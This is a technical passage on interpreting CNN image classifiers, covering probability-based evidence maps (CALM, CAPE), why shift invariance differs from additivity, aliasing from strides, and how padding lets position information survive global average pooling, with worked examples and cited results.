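A difference map against one rival can still mislead about probabilities, because a cell that favours "dog" over "cat" may favour "hen" even more. The 2018 study of multiclass additive models gives a real example from a model of infant mortality with 12 outcomes. When plotted relative to survival, the risk of every cause of death fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the causes did not differ more. A correction then made each curve follow the predicted probability of its own outcome, and the curve for accidents showed a lower risk of death for the smallest babies.

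Setpal and Liu also used difference maps in training, by penalizing any difference between the right class and a rival in background cells. They tested this on a dataset in which waterbirds appear by water and landbirds on land during training, with the backgrounds swapped in some test images. A normally trained ResNet-50 got 41.7% of the swapped images right, and theirs got 73.3%. This suggests that the maps track something the network uses. However, another method that used the same object outlines but no difference maps reached 72.7%, so the outlines may account for much of the gain. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%.

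### CALM: a sum of probabilities over locations

Kim and colleagues' own solution is to change the classifier so that the probability itself is a sum over cells. Their method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), assumes that the cue for recognizing an image x is in one cell, z, and that nobody knows which. The probability of class y is then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

One branch of the network computes p(y|x, z), the class probabilities if the cue is in cell z. Another computes p(z|x), the probability that the cue is there. The map for class y shows the product of the two at each cell, so its values add up to the class's probability.

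Suppose the four cells had the local "dog" probabilities in the first table, and the location probabilities were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The "dog" map values would be 0.40, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.29, which sum to 0.74. If all locations were equally likely, the sum would be the plain average of the local probabilities, 0.56.

These terms add up, but they are not independent. The location probabilities must sum to 1, so a stronger cue in one cell reduces the terms of the others. The map also has no negative values. The bottom left cell, which counted heavily against "dog" in the score map, now contributes almost nothing to "dog" and 0.10 to "cat".

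The training labels don't give the cue's location, so Kim and colleagues tried two ways to train without it. The first adjusts the network directly to raise the summed probability of the right class. The second, expectation-maximization (EM), uses the network's current estimate of where the cue is, given the right class, as a training target for each cell.

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in one to three body parts. CUB lists attributes for each species, such as a black crown or a black wing, and gives the positions of the parts in each photograph. For each pair, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and scored how well the largest differences picked out the pixels of the parts that differ.

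CALM with EM scored 34.3% on average, CAM 29.6%, and the best of four gradient methods 21.4%. CALM with direct training scored 27.3%, below CAM, although its maps add up to the probability just as exactly. The advantage seems to come from EM training rather than completeness. Kim and colleagues rescaled the CAM maps before subtracting them, so the test doesn't show how well raw score differences would have done. The test also depends on the network using the listed parts, but it might use something else, such as the bird's posture.

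CALM usually reduces accuracy somewhat. With EM, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet and from 72.1% to 70.1% on OpenImages, a set of everyday objects, but rose from 70.6% to 71.8% on CUB. Direct training reduced accuracy on CUB to 59.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the simpler final step, which leaves more work for the earlier layers.

### CAPE: location weights from the class scores

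CAPE, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, also multiplies a class probability at each cell by a weight for the cell and adds up the products. But it has no separate branch for the weights. At each cell it averages the local scores over all classes, and it then applies softmax to these averages across the cells:

p(y|x) = Σ_z softmax over classes(local scores at z) · softmax over cells(average local score at z)

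In the example, the "dog" and "cat" scores average 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the four cells, which gives the cells weights of 0.387, 0.235, 0.143 and 0.235. The values in the "dog" map are 0.386, 0.063, 0.003 and 0.224, which add up to 0.676, compared with 0.73 for the original classifier.

CAPE thus takes its weights from the part of the scores shared by all classes, the only part that has no effect on the original classifier's probabilities. With the altered weights from the second table, the original classifier still gives "dog" a probability of 0.73, but CAPE would give it only 0.06. Training can correct this, because the shared part does affect CAPE's predictions.

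Using these weights without further training gave 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a plain average of the local probabilities. This would be expected if the class scores at each cell already averaged to about zero, because the weights would then be nearly equal. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained the CAPE layer to imitate the probabilities of an ordinary classifier. The trained layer reached 74.6% on ImageNet, 1.5 points below the ordinary network, and 82.2% on CUB, 1.1 points below. These drops are smaller than CALM's on ImageNet, though the two papers start from different baselines.

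CAPE's predictions are also much less confident. For one photograph of a German shepherd, the ordinary classifier gave the right class a probability of 73.9%, while CAPE gave it 32.9%. The two classifiers disagree often enough that Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE's maps to explain the original network's decisions.

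## Shift invariance and additivity are different properties

GAP with a linear head makes the class score an average of local scores and also makes it independent of how the cells are arranged. Both properties come from the same operation here, but in general a score can have either one without the other. If the "dog" score stays the same wherever the dog stands, that does not show that each part of the picture adds its own fixed amount to the score.

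### Definitions and proof

Let S(x) be the image x shifted by some number of pixels across and down. In a circular shift, pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so no pixels are lost.

A function F whose output is a grid is shift equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount:

F(S(x)) = S(F(x))

A function f is shift invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged:

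f(S(x)) = f(x)

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, requires these equations to hold for every image and every shift. Permutation invariance concerns the cells of the feature grid. A function g of the cells has this property if, for every reordering π,

g(h_π(1), h_π(2), …, h_π(n)) = g(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

A convolutional layer with a stride of one is equivariant under circular shifts if its filters wrap around at the edges. It applies the same weights at every position, so when a patch of the image moves, the layer computes the same number for it at the new position. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it is equivariant too. In a stack of such layers, shifting the input shifts the output of each layer in turn, so the whole stack F satisfies F(S(x)) = S(F(x)) for any circular shift S.

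GAP then gives the same pooled vector for the shifted image, because a circular shift of the grid only reorders its cells:

GAP(F(S(x))) = GAP(S(F(x))) = GAP(F(x))

The head receives the same vector, so the class score is invariant. The proof works for any weights and any head, linear or not.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss proved the same result and checked it on CIFAR-10. They trained one small CNN that never shrinks its grid and another that does. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but only the one without shrinking was perfectly invariant.

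GAP by itself is invariant to any rearrangement of its input cells, which is much more than the proof needs. A 7×7 grid has 49 circular shifts but about 6 × 10⁶² possible arrangements, all with the same mean. Rearranging the pixels of the image, however, can change the mean. Take a row of four pixels, 1, 1, 0, 0, and a layer that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour (wrapping around at the end) and applies ReLU. The output is 0, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. Shifting the pixels to 0, 1, 1, 0 moves the 1 in the output but doesn't change the mean. Rearranging them to 1, 0, 1, 0 gives an output of 1, 0, 1, 0 and a mean of 0.5. The layer's output depends on how neighbouring pixels differ, and a shift preserves those differences but a rearrangement generally doesn't.

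### Four ways to end a network

Shift invariance can be proved without assuming a linear head, and the averaging identity holds even if the layers are not equivariant. A grid with one channel and two cells, whose values are a and b, is enough to show that the two properties are independent. Swapping the cells is a circular shift. A score is additive across cells if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one cell, so changing b has the same effect whatever a is.

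| Ending | Example score | Score at (2, 0) | Score at (0, 2) | Gain from raising b from 0 to 2 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, linear head | (a + b)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 if a = 0, 1 if a = 2 | Invariant and additive |
| GAP, nonlinear head | ((a + b)/2)² | 1 | 1 | 1 if a = 0, 3 if a = 2 | Invariant only |
| Flattening, linear head | 3a + b | 6 | 2 | 2 if a = 0, 2 if a = 2 | Additive only |
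| Flattening, nonlinear head | (3a + b)² | 36 | 4 | 4 if a = 0, 28 if a = 2 | Neither |

The squared average expands to a²/4 + ab/2 + b²/4. The middle term depends on both cells, so the score is not additive.

The table describes what each ending guarantees for arbitrary weights. A flattened network can be invariant if training gives every cell the same weights, which turns it into GAP. Additivity also does not require the output to be linear in the features. The mean of a² and b² is both invariant and additive, and so is the mean of the local probabilities that Chowdhury and colleagues computed for ResNet-50.

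A classifier can be shift invariant without pooling. Azulay and Weiss give the example of one that uses only the power spectrum of an image, which records how strongly each rate of variation is present but not where. For an image of two pixels, a and b, the spectrum is (a + b)² and (a − b)², up to a constant factor. Swapping the pixels changes neither number, but both contain the product of a and b, so neither can be split into one term for each pixel.

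In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) designed a transformer whose features are almost perfectly equivariant and tried two ways of combining them. One averages the features over all patches of the image. The other, class attention, gathers them into an extra vector using weights that depend on the image. Both preserve invariance, but with class attention the score is no longer a plain average of local scores. Michaeli and Soudry chose class attention because it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (70.6% against 70.4%).

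Shift invariance alone therefore doesn't justify reading a class score as a sum. The justification has to come from the linear head. Treating the terms as contributions from regions of the photograph also requires knowing which pixels each cell's features depend on.

### Why real CNNs are not exactly invariant

The proof assumed a stride of one, but ResNet-50 halves its grid five times. *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolution with stride d as an ordinary convolution followed by a step that keeps only every d-th value. The ordinary convolution is equivariant, so it is discarding values that breaks equivariance.

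Keeping every second value of the signal 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the signal is shifted by one place, to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average of the full signal is 0.5 both times, but the average of the kept values changes from 0 to 1, and global average pooling at the end of the network cannot undo this.

This is aliasing, where sampling makes a rapidly varying signal indistinguishable from a slower one. Here the fastest possible alternation looks like a constant. Aliasing also makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films.

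Shifting the input of a stride-two layer by two places only moves the samples along by one, so a network with a single stride of two is still invariant to even shifts. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the step between such shifts. For ResNet-50 the step is 32 pixels in each direction, so the architecture guarantees invariance for only one in 1,024 circular shifts. Azulay and Weiss put the step for InceptionResNetV2 at 60 pixels, or one shift in 3,600. Zhang observed the same pattern inside a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Its features were exactly equivariant until the first downsampling layer, and the period doubled at each downsampling layer.

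Strides are harmless if the features vary slowly enough. Azulay and Weiss write r(x) for a feature's response at position x and xᵢ for the positions that the layer keeps. Suppose the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others by linear interpolation, with interpolation weights B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Summing over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

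where K is the total of the interpolation weights, which is the same for every kept position. A shift does not change the sum over all positions, so it cannot change the sum over the kept ones either. According to the sampling theorem, such a reconstruction needs at least two samples for each cycle of the fastest variation in the signal. The alternating signal completes a cycle every two places, so keeping every second value provides only one.

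### How often one pixel changes the prediction

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with six pretrained networks, three from the Keras software library and three from PyTorch. They ran four tests. In the first, they took a random crop of each photograph and moved the crop window diagonally by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. In the third, they repeated the second test with the background filled in from nearby colours. In the fourth, they kept the photograph in place but enlarged it by one pixel.

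The table gives the share of photographs for which the predicted class changed in the first two tests.

| Network | Library | Moved crop | Moved on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |

Nobody searched for a shift that would fool the network, so these were not adversarial examples. They were also not all near-ties between two classes. On the black background, the probability of the originally predicted class changed by 0.086 on average for PyTorch's ResNet-50.

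VGG16 flattens its final grid and ResNet-50 averages it, yet ResNet-50 was no more stable than VGG16 in PyTorch and much less stable in Keras. The networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that GAP is useless. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) is more informative because it adds GAP to VGG-based networks. This greatly improved their invariance, but accuracy still rose and fell periodically, peaking where the shift matched the stride.

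All the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had been trained on randomly shifted crops. The chance that a shift would change the prediction was close to zero for photographs that resembled the training images, but it approached 30% for the least typical photographs. Training therefore made the predictions stable mainly for familiar kinds of photographs and did not make the networks shift-invariant in general.

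### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes variations too fast for the samples to capture. Zhang applied this to CNNs by replacing each strided layer with the same layer at a stride of one, followed by a blur and a sampling step.

His example is the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A layer takes the larger of each pair of neighbours and keeps every second result, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal first shifts by one place, the layer gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the average changes from 0.5 to 1. With a blur before the sampling step, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The individual values still differ, but both average 0.75.

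On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often a network assigned the same class to two randomly shifted crops of a photograph. For ResNet-50, blurring raised this consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. ResNet-101, which has about twice as many layers, was only 89.8% consistent without blurring.

The improvement is modest because nonlinear steps can reintroduce the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions. The following example, adapted from theirs, blurs a signal with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keeps every second value, subtracts 10, and applies ReLU.

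| Step | Signal | Signal shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blurred | 0, 2, 8, 12, 8, 2, 0 | 2, 8, 12, 8, 2, 0, 0 |
| Sampled | 0, 8, 8, 0 (sum 16) | 2, 12, 2, 0 (sum 16) |
| After subtracting 10 and ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 2, 0, 0 (sum 2) |

Blurring makes the two sums equal, but one response is spread over two cells and the other is concentrated in one. Only the concentrated response passes the threshold.

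### Choosing the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, avoid this problem by changing which values the layer keeps. With a stride of two, the layer can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values in a row. An image has four such sets. A one-pixel shift swaps the sets and may move the values within them, but the values stay the same. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the set with the largest norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For the alternating signal, it keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after the shift. The two results are identical up to a shift, and remain so after a later ReLU.

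For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, adaptive sampling raised consistency under circular shifts from 80.4% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On CIFAR-10, networks with adaptive sampling were perfectly consistent even before training, as expected, since the consistency comes from the architecture.

The guarantee covers circular shifts, which do not occur when a camera moves. Instead, pixels leave the picture on one side and new ones enter on the other. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 had a consistency of 95.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.8% for the standard network.

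Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A one-pixel shift in at least one direction changed ResNet-50's prediction for 13.6% of them, compared with 2.7% for a CNN that is provably invariant to circular shifts. In a stricter test, they used each network's feature vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. A one-pixel shift could change the picture found for 53.7% of the photographs with ResNet-50 and for 10.2% with the other CNN.

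Their own remedy scores every possible crop of the photograph with a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the unmodified classifier, so two slightly shifted copies of a photograph usually produce the same crop. For DINOv2, a large transformer, the share of predictions that a one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Because this works with any classifier, we can't infer from the added stability how the classifier combines evidence.

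### Normalization, half-pixel shifts and Gaussian-Hermite sampling

CNNs also contain normalization layers, which subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, then multiply by learned factors and add learned constants. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella prove in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) that such a layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts exactly when the learned factors and constants are the same at every position. Equivariance to shifts by fractions of a pixel also requires the layer to compute its standard deviation over all positions, not separately at each one.

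Batch normalization, which ResNets use, meets the conditions for both whole-pixel and fractional shifts. The normalization in ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, meets only the whole-pixel condition. On real ResNet-18 features, the error under fractional shifts was about 0.000001 for batch normalization and 0.002 for ConvNeXt's normalization. Normalization therefore does not cause ResNet-50's instability.

Fractions of a pixel matter because objects do not move in whole-pixel steps. Michaeli and Soudry added adaptive sampling to a small transformer and measured 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% for half-pixel shifts. Their alias-free version, which also filters out the fast variations that nonlinear steps create, reached 99.5% and 99.4%, respectively. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard model.

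Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, replace the sampling step. Their layer finds the largest value in the feature map and uses its position as the centre. It represents the map as a combination of smooth wave-like patterns around that point, then builds a smaller map from these patterns. Because the centre moves with the image, the smaller map is the same after any circular shift.

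The method reached 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32×32-pixel images. Adaptive sampling also reached 100%, so the new method improved only accuracy, which rose from 77.1% to 77.9% on CIFAR-100. Both methods took about ten times as long as ordinary max pooling. Singh and colleagues did not test their method on ImageNet, and their proof, like Chaman and Dokmanić's, covers only circular shifts.

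Some of these remedies make the cells less independent, so a network can gain invariance while its class score moves further from a sum of independent regional contributions. Adaptive sampling compares norms over the whole map, so brightening one corner of a photograph can change which samples are chosen and alter the features everywhere. In Singh and colleagues' layer, a new largest value in one corner would move the centre for the entire map. The alias-free transformer divides all its features by a standard deviation that depends on the whole image. Batch normalization does not create this dependence in a trained network, because it uses fixed statistics stored during training.

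### What a shift does to the averaging identity

The averaging identity applies to each image separately, so it holds even when shift invariance fails. Suppose each sampled value in the alternating signal is a cell, and the head has a weight of 1 and no constant. The local scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 before the shift and 1, 1, 1, 1 after it. The class score equals their average both times, so it jumps from 0 to 1. The jump can also be read from the evidence maps, because it equals the average change in the local scores.

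A lack of shift invariance limits how far a contribution generalizes. In the rent model, a balcony adds 200 euros in every flat. But in a CNN with strides, a dog's ear that adds 0.2 to the "dog" score in one photograph may add a different amount if the image shifts by a pixel. The 0.2 is correct for that photograph, but it is not a fixed value for similar ears.

The class score can also stay the same after a shift while the heatmap changes. With the same head, Zhang's blurred signals give local scores of 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it. The class score is 0.75 both times, but the heatmap goes from striped to flat. By contrast, the output of Singh and colleagues' layer stays the same when the object moves, so a heatmap of that output would also stay in place unless someone recorded the original centre and moved the map back.

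If all layers are equivariant, the CAM moves exactly with the image, because it applies the same weights at every cell. Some other explanation methods need an extra condition because they measure a pixel's importance by comparing the image with a reference image, called the baseline. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023), a perfectly invariant model guarantees that the resulting map will follow the object only if the baseline looks the same after a shift, as a uniformly grey image does.

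## How position still affects the score after averaging

Global average pooling ignores how the cells are arranged, but a cell's position in the grid can still affect the average if the numbers in its vector depend on that position. When Lin and colleagues introduced the method, they wrote that it "sums out the spatial information", which is true only of the arrangement of the cells.

Strides make the class score depend on position, except when the image shifts by a multiple of the total stride (32 pixels for ResNet-50). The edges of the image also make the score depend on position, even for those shifts.

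### A filter at the edge of the image

A 3×3 filter centred on an edge pixel needs values from beyond the edge. Most CNNs use zeros there, which is called zero padding. This problem did not arise in the proof of shift invariance because we assumed filters that wrap around.

Applied to a row of five pixels, a filter with weights 0, 0, 1 replaces each pixel's value with the value on its right. A bright pixel therefore moves one place to the left, or drops out of the row if it is in first place.

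| Place of the bright pixel | Input | After one layer | Mean | After two layers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | all zeros | 0 | all zeros | 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | all zeros | 0 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| Fifth | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

The mean depends on where the bright pixel was, and each additional layer extends the effect one place inwards. With wrap-around, the pixel would re-enter on the right, and every mean would be 0.2. Other kinds of padding don't remove this dependence. If the layer repeats the edge pixel instead of adding a zero, a bright pixel in first place is still lost, and one in fifth place is counted twice.

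A filter can also detect the padding. In a uniform row of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, a filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because the first pixel's neighbour is a padded zero. A later layer can combine this edge signal with other features. If one channel is 1 at a dog's ear and another is 1 at the left edge, ReLU(ear + edge − 1) is 1 only for an ear at the left edge. Averaging this new channel discards where in the map it responded, but the channel responds only to an ear at the left edge, and the linear head has a separate weight for it.

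With enough channels, a network could preserve all the information in the grid through the pooling. Suppose the last convolutional layer reserved a block of channels for each cell and put each cell's features only in its own block. The pooled vector would then contain the whole flattened grid, divided by the number of cells. ResNet-50 would need 100,352 channels for this but has 2,048, so it can preserve only a fraction of the information this way.

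### How far the effect of the edge reaches

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network to tell whether a patch lay at the top left or the bottom right of an image. The network had a single 5×5 filter, zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling. The patches were identical in both classes, yet the network classified the images perfectly. Max pooling ignores the arrangement of the cells, as averaging does, so the features must have encoded the location.

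They then added black borders of up to 512 pixels around the images to test how far from the edge this works. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with a 128-pixel border, which is wider than the distance from any pixel in a 224×224 photograph to its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels). Networks with filters pretrained on ImageNet could do this further from the edge than networks with random filters, so ordinary training seems to extend the effect.

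Another of their experiments tested whether a network uses absolute location when the task doesn't require it. Each image had a red and a green square on a black background, and the network had to identify which was on the left. In the training images, red-left pairs were always near the top and green-left pairs near the bottom. With zero padding, the network classified 99.8% of test images correctly when they had the same bias, but only 8.4% when the two heights were swapped. Chance accuracy was 50%, so the network had mostly learned to use the pair's height.

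With wrap-around padding, accuracy was 73.7% on both test sets. With "full" padding, which adds a border of zeros wide enough for every filter weight to be applied to every pixel, accuracy was 89.7% on both. Kayhan and van Gemert recommended full padding as the remedy.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, repeated the test on a grey background. With full padding, accuracy on the swapped images was 89.2% on black but 4.8% on grey. The two border mechanisms can explain this difference. Full padding keeps responses from dropping off the grid, and on black the added zeros also blend into the background, but on grey they form a frame that filters can detect. The criticism therefore applies to full padding as a remedy. Ordinary zero padding did badly on the swapped images with either background (3.2% and 5.0%),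 while wrap-around padding again gave equal accuracy on both test sets.

### Reading the location from the pooled vector

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image in one square of a black 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 grid and trained two network designs with global average pooling to predict which square it was in. The first, GAPNet, is a ResNet-18 without its linear head. Its last convolutional layer has one channel per square, and the average of each channel is the score for that square. The second, PermuteNet, keeps the linear head but randomly shuffles the pooled channels before passing them to it. Islam and colleagues also trained both designs to classify the object in the image.

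| Task | Network | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | GAPNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location | PermuteNet | 78.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Location | Guessing | 11.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Object | GAPNet | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Object | PermuteNet | 73.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

These figures are for zero padding. GAPNet also located every image when the padding mirrored or repeated the edge pixels. Aliasing cannot explain the result, because the squares are 32 pixels apart, which equals the total stride of a standard ResNet-18.

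The layers before the average learn to make channel 6 respond when the picture is in square 6, wherever in the channel's map that response falls. The average preserves which channel responded. Shuffling the channels destroys this code, because the head can no longer match a channel to a square.

PermuteNet still does much better than guessing. If the head gives all channels the same weight for a class, that class's score depends only on the sum of the channels, which shuffling doesn't change. The earlier layers can make this sum larger or smaller depending on the location, and this one number is enough to tell some of the squares apart.

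Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends on the order of the channels and that object identity largely does not. The claim about object identity is less secure, because the object task always has ten classes, while the location task has 9, 25 or 49 and so gets harder as the grid grows. With nine squares, PermuteNet classified locations more accurately than objects, although shuffling had reduced its accuracy more on location.

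GAPNet was also trained specifically to output location. Its perfect score shows how much position information a pooled vector can hold, but a network trained to recognize dogs and cats may keep much less.

### What ordinary classifiers keep and use

In their supplement, Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a 1×1 convolution, followed by GAP, to identify the square. By the averaging identity, this is the same as training a new linear head on the pooled vector. This head could recover the location, but a version with shuffled channels could not. An ordinary classifier's pooled vector therefore contains location information that a linear head can recover.

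This information affects a class score only if the weights for that class use it. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) found 81 filters in a pretrained ResNet-50 that respond distinctively to the padded border, about 2% of its filters of size 3×3 or larger. They switched only these filters from zero padding to mirrored padding, without retraining. Over the ImageNet validation images, the total probability for "cheetah" rose by 10% and that for "drum" fell by 9%. The same change to 81 other filters had little effect on most classes.

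The border affects class scores but rarely changes the prediction. Among the 5,000 images whose scores changed most, only 67 got a different predicted class.

Kayhan and van Gemert compared the effects of the edges and of aliasing by training ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and measuring its consistency under shifts. Consistency was 90.2% for the standard network, 91.4% with full padding, 91.7% with Zhang's blurring and 92.8% with both. Using both remedies improved consistency more than using either alone, as one would expect if they address different causes.

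Moving an object within the frame also affects accuracy. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at the centre or in the top right corner. A ResNet-50 classified 38.6% of 56×56-pixel objects correctly at the centre and 32.5% in the corner. For 112×112-pixel objects, it got 65.9% and 64.2% right, so size mattered far more than position. Padding may not be the main reason for the gap, since moving an object also changes which part of the background it covers. On backgrounds from other photographs, the gap shrank to 1.7 percentage points for the small objects and disappeared for the large ones.

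Researchers disagree about how much the type of padding matters. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small extra network to predict a map of positions from a CNN's features. The extra network did better with zero padding than with mirrored, repeated or wrap-around padding. Lin, Lee and colleagues found that the scores from this method varied more between repeated runs than between types of padding.

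They instead cropped large satellite images and compared the features a network computes with padding to those it computes with the real surroundings. In ResNet-50 with zero padding, the ratio of this difference to the ordinary variation in the features rose from 0.09 before training to 0.82 after training on ImageNet. It also rose with four other types of padding, to between 0.66 and 0.75. However, this measure counts any error that padding causes near the edge, including errors that don't reveal the location. Wrap-around padding, for instance, fills the border with the wrong scenery but treats every position alike.

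Training can also reduce the dependence on position. Islam and colleagues penalized differences between the pooled vectors of two crops of the same photograph. On CIFAR-100, this raised a ResNet-18's consistency under shifts of up to eight pixels from 70.1% to 85.6%, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, consistency rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out that sensitivity to position may help with images that are always framed the same way, such as photographs of the retina. Bruintjes (2026), in *Learning with Spatial Biases in Vision Models*, concludes that the value of this sensitivity depends on the data.

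### Stripes in the last layer's weights

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, found what may be another trace of position in ordinary classifiers. For each filter in a layer, they reduced the weights across input channels to three values per position and displayed these as colours. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), ResNet-50 and VGG19, the filters showed horizontal stripes because the weights changed from row to row but hardly from left to right. AlexNet, which they describe as having no pooling before its fully connected layers, showed no stripes.

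They then trained a simplified network under different conditions. Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees turned the stripes vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs and not from a bug. Removing global average pooling made the stripes disappear, but it also gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted. Both results also held in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. In VGG19, rotation turned the stripes too, but they remained without the pooling.

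Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that the stripes are a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. For example, a filter could have positive weights for sky in its top row and for grass in its bottom row. It would then respond to sky above grass, and the average would keep that response wherever the horizon is in the picture.

The experiments support a link between pooling and stripes, but they don't test whether the stripes preserve information or whether class scores depend on that information. When the network averaged only along each row, which keeps vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared in the one before it. This result doesn't fit the hypothesis well, and Petrov and colleagues called it surprising.

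Even if the hypothesis is right, stripes differ from border effects. A network can detect "sky above grass" and still be shift invariant, because this is a relative position that moves with the scene. It is not shift invariant if it detects an absolute position, such as "ear at the left edge".

### Shuffling the late layers

If late layers depend heavily on spatial order, destroying that order should make the classifier much less accurate. Fan, Xian and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) by randomly shuffling the values within each channel's map before a convolution. They shuffled each channel differently, so the values that had formed one cell's vector ended up in different cells.

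A VGG-16 trained normally on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 74.1%. Shuffling the inputs to the last 30% of its convolutional layers at test time reduced this to 23.5%. But a network trained with the shuffling also reached 74.1%, and it still reached 71.4% with the last 54% of layers shuffled.

On ImageNet, fewer of the late layers could do without spatial order. Shuffling spatial positions in the last 6% of ResNet-50's layers during training and testing lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 74.7%, and doing so in the last 2% of ResNet-152's layers lowered it from 77.7% to 76.6%. VGG-16 did slightly better with the last 8% of its layers shuffled this way than it did originally.

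Fan and colleagues conclude that late layers don't need spatial information for good classification. This is compatible with the evidence that ordinary networks use it. The drop to 23.5% shows that a normally trained VGG-16 relies on spatial order, even though another VGG-16 can learn to do without it. The test doesn't isolate absolute position, because shuffling also destroys relative positions and the match between channels. Some information about location can also survive the test, because the unshuffled early layers can turn location into a difference between channels, which shuffling within each map doesn't erase.

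They also shuffled the channel order in the last 30% of layers. At test time, this reduced the normally trained network's accuracy to 1.0%, which is chance level for 100 classes. Object identity in that network therefore depended on channel order too, which is a further reason to doubt the sharp contrast Islam and colleagues draw between position and identity.

### Equal weights but unequal local scores

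*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on local scores in a traffic-light detector. The detector applies the same scoring weights at every cell, as in an evidence map, but doesn't average the results. Given an image of zeros, it produced much lower traffic-light scores in a band near the top than elsewhere.

In a road scene, a clearly visible traffic light in that band got a detection score of only 7%. Shifting the image up or down to move the light out of the band produced a high score. After Alsallakh and colleagues replaced zero padding with mirrored padding, the scores were nearly the same at all heights, apart from a small periodic variation.

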